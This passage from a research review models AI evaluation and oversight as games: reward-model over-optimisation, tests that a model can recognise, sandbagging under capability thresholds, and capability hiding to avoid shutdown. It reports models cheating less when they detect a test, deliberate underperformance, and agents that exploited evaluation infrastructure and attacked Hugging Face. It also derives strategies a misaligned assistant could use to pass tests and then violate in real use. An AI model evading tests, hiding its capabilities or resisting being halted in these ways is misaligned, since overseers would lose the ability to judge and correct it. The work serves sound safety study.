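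Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and the developer refits the reward model for each stage, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. Going from one stage to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same after each refit, and did not test the estimate.

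*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) instead makes both players policies. A leader gives an answer, and a follower tries to give one that people would prefer. A single score always implies a ranking, but the preferences of a group can form a cycle. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 30 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 70 per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. The leader picks A, because the best reply to A wins only 60 per cent of comparisons, while the best reply to B or C wins 70 per cent. The follower sees the leader's actual answer, not just its probabilities, so the leader gains nothing by randomising.

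In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a preference model favoured the follower's answer over the leader's 60.5 per cent of the time. An 8-billion-parameter version also did much better than its starting model when GPT-4 compared their answers. But the follower satisfied checkable instructions, such as length limits, on 61.9 per cent of prompts, against 67.5 per cent for the starting model. Training did not cause that drop, since the starting model scored only 59.9 per cent when put in the follower's role. The preference model stays fixed throughout, and two policies can over-optimise against it just as one can. Pásztor and colleagues name their dependence on its quality as a key limitation.

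The follower can also represent errors in the data. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), in which the policy leads and an imaginary adversary responds by changing the gaps between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers. The adversary can shift these gaps by at most $\epsilon$ on average, and within that limit the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most $2\epsilon$.

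The guarantee holds only up to that limit, which a stronger follower may exceed. In the first example, the score puts the flawed answer 2 points ahead when it should be 6 behind, an error of 8. If one comparison in a thousand has such an error, the average shift is 0.008, but if three-quarters do, it is 6. The protection may also be weaker than it sounds. Chu and colleagues show that when the gaps can take any value, the adversary lowers every policy's payoff by exactly $\epsilon$, so the same policy is best with or without the adversary. Any practical benefit must come from their algorithm, which restricts the gaps to a range and reweights the training data.

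### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

If optimising against a reward model exposes its errors, a developer could do this deliberately and ask people to label the answers it finds. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) turns this idea into a game between two language models. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer and writes another. Five preference models each estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. The payoff $u$ is the variance of these five estimates, which the leader tries to minimise and the follower tries to maximise. The game uses the preference models' disagreement as a proxy for error because nobody has labelled the new answers yet.

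Both players pay a penalty for leaving their starting policies, with weights $\tau_L$ and $\tau_F$. Formenti and colleagues prove that with finitely many prompts and answers, positive penalties, and starting policies that give every answer some probability, there is exactly one equilibrium. For a given prompt, it is

$$\omega^*(y'\mid y) = \frac{\omega_0(y'\mid y)\,e^{u(y,y')/\tau_F}}{Z_F(y)}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{-V(y)/\tau_L}}{Z_L}, \qquad V(y) = \tau_F\log Z_F(y).$$

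The proof solves the follower's problem first. Once the leader has given answer $y$, the follower faces the same penalised problem as a policy trained on a score, so the solution is the same. $V(y)$ is the highest payoff the follower can get after $y$, once its penalty is subtracted, and the leader moves towards answers with small $V(y)$.

Suppose both penalties are 0.1 and the starting policies give every option equal probability. After answer A, either of the follower's two replies produces a disagreement of 0.1. After answer B, the first reply produces 0 and the second 0.3, so the follower chooses the second 95 per cent of the time. $V$ is then about 0.24 for B and 0.1 for A, so the leader gives answer A about 80 per cent of the time.

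They also prove that a simple version of their training algorithm converges to this equilibrium if the follower learns faster than the leader. The proof does not cover the neural-network version they used in the experiments.

The experiments were small. All the policies and preference models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the "true" preferences. On unseen comparisons, the preference models' average prediction was wrong 24.3 per cent of the time overall and 40.6 per cent of the time in the tenth with the most disagreement. The error rate was even higher (47.5 per cent) on the comparisons where the average was closest to 50 per cent. But closeness to 50 per cent would make a bad payoff for the game, because the follower could maximise it by copying the leader's answer.

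After training on 2,000 prompts, the pair produced many more disputed comparisons. A comparison counts as flagged here if its disagreement would put it in the top tenth for the untrained pair:

| | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged comparisons | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged comparisons that were real errors, as a share of all | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All errors, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

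Training roughly doubled the number of flagged errors per comparison generated, but a developer usually has plenty of generated text and few human labels. Of the trained pair's flagged comparisons, 29.7 per cent were errors, while the figures for the untrained pair imply about 44 per cent. Even labelling the untrained pair's comparisons at random would have found errors 34.3 per cent of the time. On these numbers, the trained pair is the worse choice when labels are scarce, unless its errors are more useful to correct. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so it is still unknown whether the search makes an evaluator more robust.

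The five models can also make the same mistake. If they all overrate the flawed answer equally, their disagreement is zero, so the follower has no reason to examine that answer.

### Policies much stronger than those tested

None of these experiments tested a policy that could deliberately manipulate its evaluator. Gao and colleagues said their models were too weak to do so, and warned that their formulas may no longer hold once models can. Their finding that a larger policy does not over-optimise more than a smaller one may therefore not apply to current systems.

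How well a penalty for moving away from the starting policy protects also depends on how good that policy is. If a more capable starting model already gives the flawed answer 10 per cent of the time, training at $\beta = 1$ raises this to 45 per cent, and the average true value is −1.7 instead of 0.96. This happens even though the developer has not weakened the penalty and the reward model is no worse than before.

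The models also assume that a policy can only choose among answers and cannot tamper with whatever scores them. Formenti and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation exploited flaws in its infrastructure to reach the internet. The agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get a higher score, and compromised some of its systems.

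## Do tests stay informative when the tested system can recognise them?

Developers usually test a system between training and release. In the coding-assistant example of Kovařík and colleagues, the company releases the assistant only if it passes all 1,000 tests, and customers then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%, meaning here that it gains from writing insecure code in real use.

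A misaligned assistant that violated at a fixed rate of 1 per cent would pass all 1,000 tests with a probability of about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would practically rule out misalignment. But a follower that knows the company's rule can choose how often to violate.

### When tests and real use look the same

Suppose the assistant can't tell a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tasks. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. A company can impose it by running separate copies of the assistant or resetting it after each task. The assistant then has to use the same violation rate $p$ everywhere. Let a violation in real use be worth 1 to the assistant, a compliant use $u$, and staying unreleased 0. With $N$ tests and $M$ uses, its expected payoff is

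$$(1-p)^N\, M\,[\,p + (1-p)u\,].$$

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the rest is what it earns if the company releases it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best violation rate,

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{N}{(N+1)(1-u)},$$

or zero if this is negative.

If the assistant places no value on compliant use ($u = 0$), it violates with probability 1/1,001 on each use. It passes with probability $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, or 37 per cent, and then commits about 10 violations in 10,000 uses. It randomises because always complying and always violating would both earn it nothing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a lone decision-maker that remembers everything never strictly needs to randomise.

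A clean record now lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 cuts the harm to about one violation, but the chance of passing stays at 37 per cent because the assistant then violates about a tenth as often.

The figure of 37 per cent also depends on $u$ being exactly zero. Starting from full compliance, a small violation rate $p$ gains the assistant about $p(1-u)$ per use, but it adds a chance of about $Np$ of losing a release worth $u$ per use. The assistant therefore never violates if $Nu \ge 1-u$, or

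$$u \ge \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 1,000 tests, a compliant use has to be worth only 1/1,001 of a violation.

| Value of a compliant use | Violation rate | Chance of passing | Violations if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 1/1,001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The negative values describe an assistant that would rather stay unreleased than comply. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) proved in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* that such an assistant's chance of passing shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows. So as long as tests and real use look the same to a misaligned assistant, extra tests either deter it or catch it, unless it is almost indifferent between complying and staying unreleased.

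Chen and colleagues also found that an evaluator can sometimes do better by tolerating failures. Suppose a misaligned system gets 9 from a violation and −1 from complying, while the evaluator gets −1 from a violation and 1 from compliance. Release is worthwhile for the system as long as it has to comply no more than 90 per cent of the time. If the evaluator demands a perfect record over many tests, it excludes the system and gets nothing from it. If it commits to a pass mark just under 90 per cent, the system complies about 90 per cent of the time in both tests and real use, and the evaluator gets about 0.8 per use. The commitment matters because an evaluator that expects this behaviour would want to release the system whatever its score, and the system would then have no reason to comply.

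If the system remembers its earlier tests, the evaluator can draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret. This works only if the evaluator is bound to release the system after the drawn number of tests, even when that number is very small. Chen and colleagues proved that without commitment, a limited number of tests is useless against a misaligned system with full memory. Tests can still screen out a misaligned system with imperfect recall.

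### When the system sometimes knows where it is

A more capable assistant may notice evidence of whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues analyse a case in which this evidence is rare but never misleading. The assistant sometimes sees proof that a task is a test or that it is real, and otherwise learns nothing. A misaligned assistant complies when it knows the task is a test and violates when it knows the task is real, so it only has to choose what to do when it sees no proof.

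Suppose first that only real use ever gives itself away, in a share $r$ of uses, and that $u = 0$. An assistant that complies whenever it is unsure passes every test and still collects $r$ per use on average. Violating at a small rate when unsure would gain it $1-r$ times that rate, but would put the release at risk in all $N$ tests. Complying is better if $Nr \ge 1-r$, or

$$r \ge \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

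This is the earlier condition with $r$ in place of $u$. An assistant has a reason to behave well in tests if it values being released, and here it values release because of the violations it can then commit safely. With 1,000 tests, the tests stop catching misaligned assistants once the assistants can recognise one in 1,001 real uses as real. Running more tests lowers that threshold. Even an assistant that values compliant use and would otherwise never commit a violation will commit one whenever it knows a task is real.

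Kovařík and colleagues give an example from ordinary products. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges in testing, but began rejecting them after a firmware update that HP had programmed to take effect several months later. No test run before the update took effect could have exposed the change.

Evidence that appears only in tests has a different effect. If the assistant recognises a share $s$ of tests, seeing no proof makes real use more likely, so it violates more often when unsure. Its best rate is then

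$$\frac{1}{(1-s)(N+1)}.$$

The evaluator will catch the system on some of the tests it fails to recognise. Multiplying this rate by the share $1-s$ of unrecognised tests gives a violation rate per test of $1/(N+1)$, the same as before, so the system's chance of passing stays at 37 per cent. Recognising 90 per cent of the tests has about the same effect as deleting them, and the evaluator can compensate by running ten times as many tests.

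| What the assistant can recognise | Chance of passing | Violations if released after 1,000 tests | Violations if released after 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% of tests | 37% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% of tests | 37% | 999 | 100 |
| 1% of real uses | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of real uses | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All tests and all real uses | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row describes the Volkswagen case, in which diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. In the rows where the assistant recognises a few real uses, testing still restrains it on the other uses, because it can't rule out a test there. But a clean record is no longer evidence about whether it is misaligned.

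A fixed number of tests eventually stops working as the assistant gets better at recognising them. Once it recognises more than 99.9 per cent of 1,000 tests, it violates in every real use that follows, and at 99.99 per cent it passes nine times out of ten. The evaluator can delay this by adding tests, but not when the evidence appears only in real use.

Chen and colleagues proved that enough tests will almost surely catch a misaligned system that would rather stay unreleased than comply, provided that everything it might observe in real use also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. The observations may still be strong evidence of whether a task is a test or real, as long as none of them proves that it is real. An evaluator can therefore tolerate many unconvincing tests if the rest cover everything that the system will meet after release. It can also limit real inputs to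 kinds that the tests include.

### When harm looks like honest work

So far, any violation in a test has exposed the assistant. Kovařík and colleagues add a "pretend" action, which partly serves a misaligned system's aims but which the evaluator cannot distinguish from compliance. It is worth $v$ to the assistant, more than compliance but less than an open violation. The assistant then never complies, because pretending is always better and carries no risk.

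The system's choice between pretending and open violation follows the same formula, with $v$ in place of $u$. If $v$ is at least $1/(N+1)$, it pretends every time, so it passes all the tests without needing to recognise any of them and does hidden harm in all 10,000 uses. With $v = 0.1$, this earns it 1,000, while the most it could expect from open violations was less than 4. Adding tests only makes open violations less attractive, so the evaluator has to get better at judging the work.

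The company in this game therefore faces limits on at least two of the assistant's abilities: finding proof that a task is real, and doing harm that the evaluator can't see. With 1,000 tests, either ability defeats the mechanism once it reaches about one part in a thousand.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model records of tests and of real use and asking which is which. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always rates tests higher scores 1.

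An early benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 records from 61 datasets to measure how well models can tell when they are being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of nine models, scoring 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents using tools, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. People scored 0.996 on the agent records. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer records, using the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

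Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.83 on the first benchmark and 0.76 on the second. The models acting as judges also respond partly to the style of whichever model produced the record. Every judge rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, and Li and colleagues traced 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real conversations to this. They also had to assume that the judges answered honestly.

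An evaluator cannot judge from an average score whether its tests still work. A model that recognises 78 per cent of tests with certainty and guesses on everything else scores 0.89, as does one that recognises 78 per cent of real uses with certainty and guesses on the rest. In the game above, the first model passes 37 per cent of the time and then commits about 45 violations, while the second always passes and commits 7,800. A model that recognises just 1 per cent of real uses would score 0.505, barely better than guessing, and the tests would never catch it. To apply the game to a real model, an evaluator would need to know how often the model is certain that a task is real. The Decoder reports that the models in the Needham study guessed "test" too often, which suggests that they were seldom sure of being in real use, but those models are now old.

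Other researchers look for awareness that the model shows without being asked about it. Some read the model's written reasoning, and others use probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that the model internally distinguished tests from real use, though nobody had trained it to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated the two in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7.

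For its recent Claude models, Anthropic has a judge model score how strongly such internal evidence connects test awareness to a choice the model makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) provides the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 below. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the OpenAI figures, which come from a study that compared a safety test with similar situations in real coding work. Li and colleagues collected the two older results.

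| Model | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning mentions a test, in runs that test for scheming | up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model says it is being tested, early and late in training | 20%, rising to 80% |
| Six OpenAI models | Reasoning mentions a test, during the test | 57.0–83.7% |
| Six OpenAI models | Reasoning mentions a test, during real use | 4.6–23.5% |
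| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal evidence links awareness to a choice, in audits | 43% |

On the same measure, Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 scored 36, 35 and 32 per cent. Rates based on written reasoning are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the research group Neo Research also found test awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

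### What models do when they recognise a test

The game predicts that a misaligned system will behave better in tests than in real use, and some recent results fit this. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. This comparison is tentative because it used one task and the work took a couple of days. Across a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as any other model. But it exploited a flaw in a task that wasn't built as a trap, so its good benchmark score may partly reflect skill at spotting traps.

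Researchers can also weaken a model's internal signal for being in a test to see how its behaviour changes. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card reporting that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when Anthropic did this to one Claude model. The model's awareness of being tested had therefore made it look somewhat safer than it was.

OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) checked whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. All six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. When a model guessed the purpose correctly, it respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions,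 the rate was 22.8 per cent, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The tests matched the real cases only approximately.

Training can produce a similar gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed, exploitable tasks. This version refused harmful requests like the normal one did, unless the prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

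A test can therefore understate or overstate harm, and an evaluator can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Overstating harm may delay a safe system, whereas understating it lets a dangerous one through. The game describes understated harm, so its predictions are better read as a worst case than as a description of how current models usually behave. A system may also score badly on purpose to win looser limits, which raises separate questions about permissions.

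### Whether realistic tests can keep pace

Tests may stay informative because evaluators have better material than they used to. They can replay real conversations with a new model in place of the old one, and *AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, reports that this and simulated deployment measure misbehaviour more accurately than earlier methods. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. More capable AI can also help to write the tests. If the game model is right, only a modest share of the tests needs to be convincing, provided that those tests cover what happens in real use.

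OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds this problem even in simulations built from real conversations, because the simulated replies from software tools can be inconsistent. Models also learn about testing from what people write about it. The same digest describes research in which training data about evaluation design made models score as safer on benchmarks.

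Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the balance between attack and defence in war, and leave open which side gains more from rising capability. The game suggests that the evaluator's harder job is to keep the model from finding proof that a task is real. Replayed conversations help because they contain most of what real users do, but they always predate the model's release. Like the printers' start date, anything that could only have happened after the release may show the model that it is no longer in a test. Removing every such clue would be difficult when the model has internet access.

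Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than it can measure, and that it plans to keep lines of argument for their safety besides realistic tests. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can notice and evade audits, and trusting a clean result less when the model is good at this. Inspecting a model's internal activity may be harder to fool than a behavioural test, though Kovařík and colleagues caution that a model could adapt to that too.

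Evaluators can also keep checking after release. Under the game's assumptions, the assistant faces no penalty for a violation in real use, so proof that a task is real is very valuable to it. If the company inspects some real uses and can withdraw the assistant, a violation is risky even with that proof. The audit condition from earlier then applies, and the company needs a high enough detection rate on real work, where it usually doesn't know the right answer in advance.

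## Should permissions depend on measured capability if capability can be hidden?

Developers also test what a system can do and base its permissions partly on the results. If a high score brings tighter limits, a system has a reason to sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its real ability on an evaluation. The misaligned coding assistant in the previous section hid its violations rather than its skills.

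### How safety policies turn scores into permissions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve AI developers and lists capability thresholds as one of their shared elements. A threshold is a level of ability, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, beyond which a developer needs stronger safeguards. Bergemann and colleagues interpret such a policy as a mechanism in which the developer publicly commits to a rule that sets permissions based on evaluation results.

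OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI first designated a model Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was coming.

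Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels that could pose severe risks. In the 2025 wording that Bergemann and colleagues quote, a model that reaches such a level becomes generally available only after a company body has judged the safety case adequate. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the current version for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

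Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm remains unlikely. But Anthropic offers the most demanding measures as recommendations to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the policy's first version promised a pause if safeguards were not ready, so the 2026 version is a weaker commitment.

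Under all three policies, a high score brings stricter requirements. A developer can meet them with better safeguards, but until it does, a system that looks weaker faces fewer restrictions.

### A model with a limit on actions

In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, a system's type consists of what it can do, what it knows and what it prefers. The overseer does not know the type but can base permissions on the system's report, which may be a test score, a request for approval, an interview or a record from a trial period. A capable system can imitate a weaker one by withholding evidence of its ability, but a weak system cannot produce evidence of abilities it lacks.

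A revelation principle holds in this setting. Anything an overseer can achieve with some mechanism, it can also achieve with one where the system does best by reporting its type honestly and then acting as recommended. The overseer therefore only needs to consider mechanisms of this kind. They have to deter a double deviation, in which a system looks weak in the test and then does something dangerous after release.

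Their sandbagging example reduces this to a few numbers. The situation calls for an action of size $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be the size of a change to a company's software. The system observes $\theta$ and chooses an action $a$. The overseer loses $(a-\theta)^2$, while the system loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so the system would like every action to be larger by its bias $b$. Its capability $c$ is the largest action it can take, and its bias is a known function $b(c)$ of that capability. The overseer can set a cap $\bar a$, such as a spending limit, on the actions it permits. The system then chooses

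$$a = \min\{\theta + b,\; c,\; \bar a\}.$$

Suppose first that the overseer knows $c$. Raising the cap a little helps when the right action lies above it, but hurts when the right action lies just below it and the system overshoots. For a cap larger than the bias, the net gain per unit is

$$(1-\bar a)^2 - b^2,$$

which reaches zero at $\bar a = 1-b$. A system with a bias of 0.25 should therefore have a cap of 0.75. The ideal cap is $\min\{c,\,1-b(c)\}$, since a cap above $c$ has no effect.

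### Why caps can only rise with the score

Now the overseer sees only a score $\hat c$ and sets a cap $\bar a(\hat c)$ based on it. A system with capability $c$ can get any score up to $c$. A looser cap never hurts the system, which keeps all its old options and gains new ones. If some lower score $\hat c < c$ earned a looser cap than $c$ does, the system would aim for that lower score. Honest scoring is therefore a best response only if $\bar a(\hat c) \le \bar a(c)$ whenever $\hat c < c$, meaning the cap never falls as the score rises. Any cap that meets this condition is enforceable, because the system gains nothing by hiding ability.

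How well the overseer can do depends on how bias changes with capability. If bias falls as capability rises, the ideal cap rises too, and the overseer does as well as if it knew every system's capability. For example, suppose bias is $b = 0.5 - 0.4c$ for capabilities $c$ between 0.5 and 1. The ideal cap is then 0.84 for a system with capability 0.85 and 0.90 for a system with capability 1. The stronger system has no reason to look weaker, because it would get a tighter cap. The weaker system is more biased and would like the looser cap, but it cannot reach the score required to get it.

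If bias rises with capability, evaluation achieves no more than a single cap for everyone. Take $b = 0.4c - 0.1$, with $c$ equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The ideal cap equals $c$ up to a capability of about 0.79 and then falls, reaching 0.70 for the most capable system. If the overseer announced these caps, every system above 0.79 would score 0.79 and get the loosest cap on offer. The only variation the overseer could enforce would give looser caps to higher scores, and those come from the more biased systems. The best common cap $a^*$ depends on the average squared bias of the systems it restricts:

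$$a^* = 1 - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,[\,b(c)^2 \mid c > a^*\,]}.$$

Here that gives 0.749. The table shows the overseer's average loss under different rules, in thousandths.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No cap | 39.6 |
| No cap below a threshold score of 0.79, ideal caps above it | 39.6 |
| Ideal cap for whatever score the system gets | 37.2 |
| Common cap of 0.749 | 37.1 |
| Ideal cap for the true capability | 37.0 |

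Hiding capability does little damage in this example, because the common cap provides more than 95 per cent of the benefit of full knowledge. The threshold rule does much worse. It leaves low scorers unrestricted, so every capable system scores below 0.79 and then uses its full ability. Of the rules in the table, it is closest to a policy that adds restrictions only when a test shows a dangerous skill.

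The rule that sets the ideal cap for each score avoids most of this loss because it never permits a larger action than the system has shown it can take. In the model, this restriction does not hold back honest systems, since they could not do more anyway. In practice, it would also block useful work that nobody thought to test.

In the remaining case, bias rises and then falls as capability grows. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, bias is 0.08 at capabilities of 0.5 and 1 and peaks at 0.48 halfway between them. If capability is again uniformly distributed, the best rule gives every system between about 0.57 and 0.84 the same cap, 0.57. Above that range, the cap rises with the score and reaches 0.92. The most capable systems then reveal their capability, because a high enough score separates them from the more biased systems in the middle.

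These results assume that a system's score affects only its permissions. The general framework also allows rewards, and its condition for honest reporting can fail only if systems could imitate each other in a circle. Weak systems cannot imitate strong ones, so an overseer that could also reward high scores could enforce caps that fall as scores rise. In the rising-bias example, the most capable system gains 0.027 in payoff by underperforming to score 0.79, so a reward worth more than that would remove its reason to hide. But the overseer would have to know what the system values, and rewarding a model during training for high scores on weapons tests would also teach it about weapons.

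The quadratic loss is another limitation. It penalizes large errors more than small ones, but it does not include a rare disaster that outweighs everything else. If the most capable systems could cause one, the overseer's loss from a slightly loose cap could be far larger than the table shows. Bergemann and colleagues also consider only upper limits on actions. They note that other sets of permitted actions can sometimes do better, though caps came close to the best in their simulations.

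### Why aligned systems may hide too

It is tempting to treat a system that an evaluator catches sandbagging as misaligned. Mohseni describes conditions under which this inference fails. Humans can halt an AI system, and would do so if they knew it was highly capable. Continuing is worth $V$ to the system. Hiding its capability costs the system $k$, and an evaluation detects the concealment with probability $\eta$. A system that shows its capability gets nothing, because humans halt it. A system that hides gets $(1-\eta)V - k$ on average, so it hides if

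$$k < (1-\eta)\,V.$$

With $V = 10$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a system hides whenever the cost is below 7. This condition does not depend on alignment. An aligned system may value continuing because of the good it expects to do, and a misaligned one because of its own goals. Mohseni proves that, if capability and alignment are independent and highly capable systems are not too common, all highly capable systems hide in every equilibrium where systems do not randomise. If highly capable systems were common, humans might halt systems that look weak too, which would make hiding pointless. When half of the capable systems are misaligned and all of them hide, half of those the evaluator catches are also misaligned, so catching a system gives the evaluator no evidence about whether it is aligned.

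The conclusion changes if aligned systems have less to gain from hiding. Suppose continuing is worth 4 to an aligned system and 10 to a misaligned one, hiding reduces a system's payoff by 5, and the evaluator still detects 30 per cent of concealment. Before subtracting the 5, the aligned system could gain at most 2.8 from hiding, so it does not hide, while the misaligned one could gain 7 and does. Concealment is then strong evidence of misalignment. A developer could move towards this situation by training systems to accept being stopped or to be honest. Where the training works, the first lowers $V$ and the second increases the payoff a system loses by hiding. Mohseni's aligned systems care about human welfare, but they need not be honest or accept being stopped.

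Better detection reduces what every type of system gains from hiding. If the cost of hiding is 5, raising $\eta$ from 0.3 to 0.6 deters even the system that values continuing at 10, because hiding would then bring it only 4. The overseer can also stop making capability the only ground for halting a system, as Mohseni recommends. Current policies mostly do this, because they let developers keep a highly capable model if they provide enough safeguards. A system still has a reason to hide its capability if it expects those safeguards to take time or reduce its freedom.

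### Whether bias rises or falls with capability

Whether an overseer can safely relax limits for systems with higher scores depends on which of the three bias patterns holds, and the evidence does not settle this. Bergemann and colleagues mention that bias could fall because more capable systems might understand human values better and come to share them. In the cheating experiment described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than its predecessor, though this may be partly because it recognised the trap.

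OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such decisions distort comparisons between released models. If developers hold back their most misaligned models, bias may appear to fall with capability among released models, even if training tends to increase it.

An overseer that does not know a system's bias should base the cap on the average squared bias it expects, which makes uncertainty costly. If every system at some capability level has a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. If half have no bias and half have a bias of 0.4, the average is the same, but the best cap is about 0.72. Bergemann and colleagues use the word interpretability for how narrow the overseer's range of beliefs about bias is. With no cap at all, the overseer's expected loss is

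$$\bar b^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\bar b$ is the average bias and $\sigma^2$ its variance, so reducing the variance helps as much as an equal reduction in the squared average.

This uncertainty may grow with capability even if the average bias does not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as their capabilities increase. An overseer facing this problem would have to set tighter limits for its most capable systems, and test scores cannot enforce the ideal rule in that case. On current evidence, it is hard to justify relaxing limits for higher scores alone. A developer would need separate evidence that the more capable system is also better aligned.

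### How much hidden ability evaluators can recover

Elicitation means trying to get a system to show its full ability, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training. Under the model's assumptions, a system that can look slightly weaker than it is can also look weaker by any amount. Elicitation can help by limiting how much ability the system can hide.

Suppose elicitation guarantees that no system can score more than 0.1 below its true capability. In the example with rising bias, the overseer can then add 0.1 to every score before setting the cap. The most capable system scores 0.9, so the overseer treats its capability as 1 and gives it the ideal cap of 0.70. Every other system above 0.79 also scores 0.1 too low and gets the right cap. The overseer does as well as with full knowledge, even though all these systems still hide some capability. Elicitation therefore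 doesn't have to uncover all of a system's capability, as long as it reliably limits how much stays hidden.

It is doubtful whether evaluators can establish such a limit. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which models deliberately underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a skill. Models can also score poorly on tests of dangerous skills while keeping their general scores. These experiments show that models can sandbag when given a reason, but not how often they do so in ordinary evaluations.

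Bergemann and colleagues describe concealment as fairly robust to countermeasures, but one study they cite is more encouraging. In it, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often brought the skill back. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, often worked without demonstrations.

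However, these models had learned a fixed habit and were not trying to resist the extra training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so if a model never tries a skill during training, there is nothing to reward. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models resisted elicitation this way. Adding a little random noise to a model can also expose some hidden skills, but a method that works on some kinds of sandbagging does not set an upper limit on how much capability other kinds could hide.

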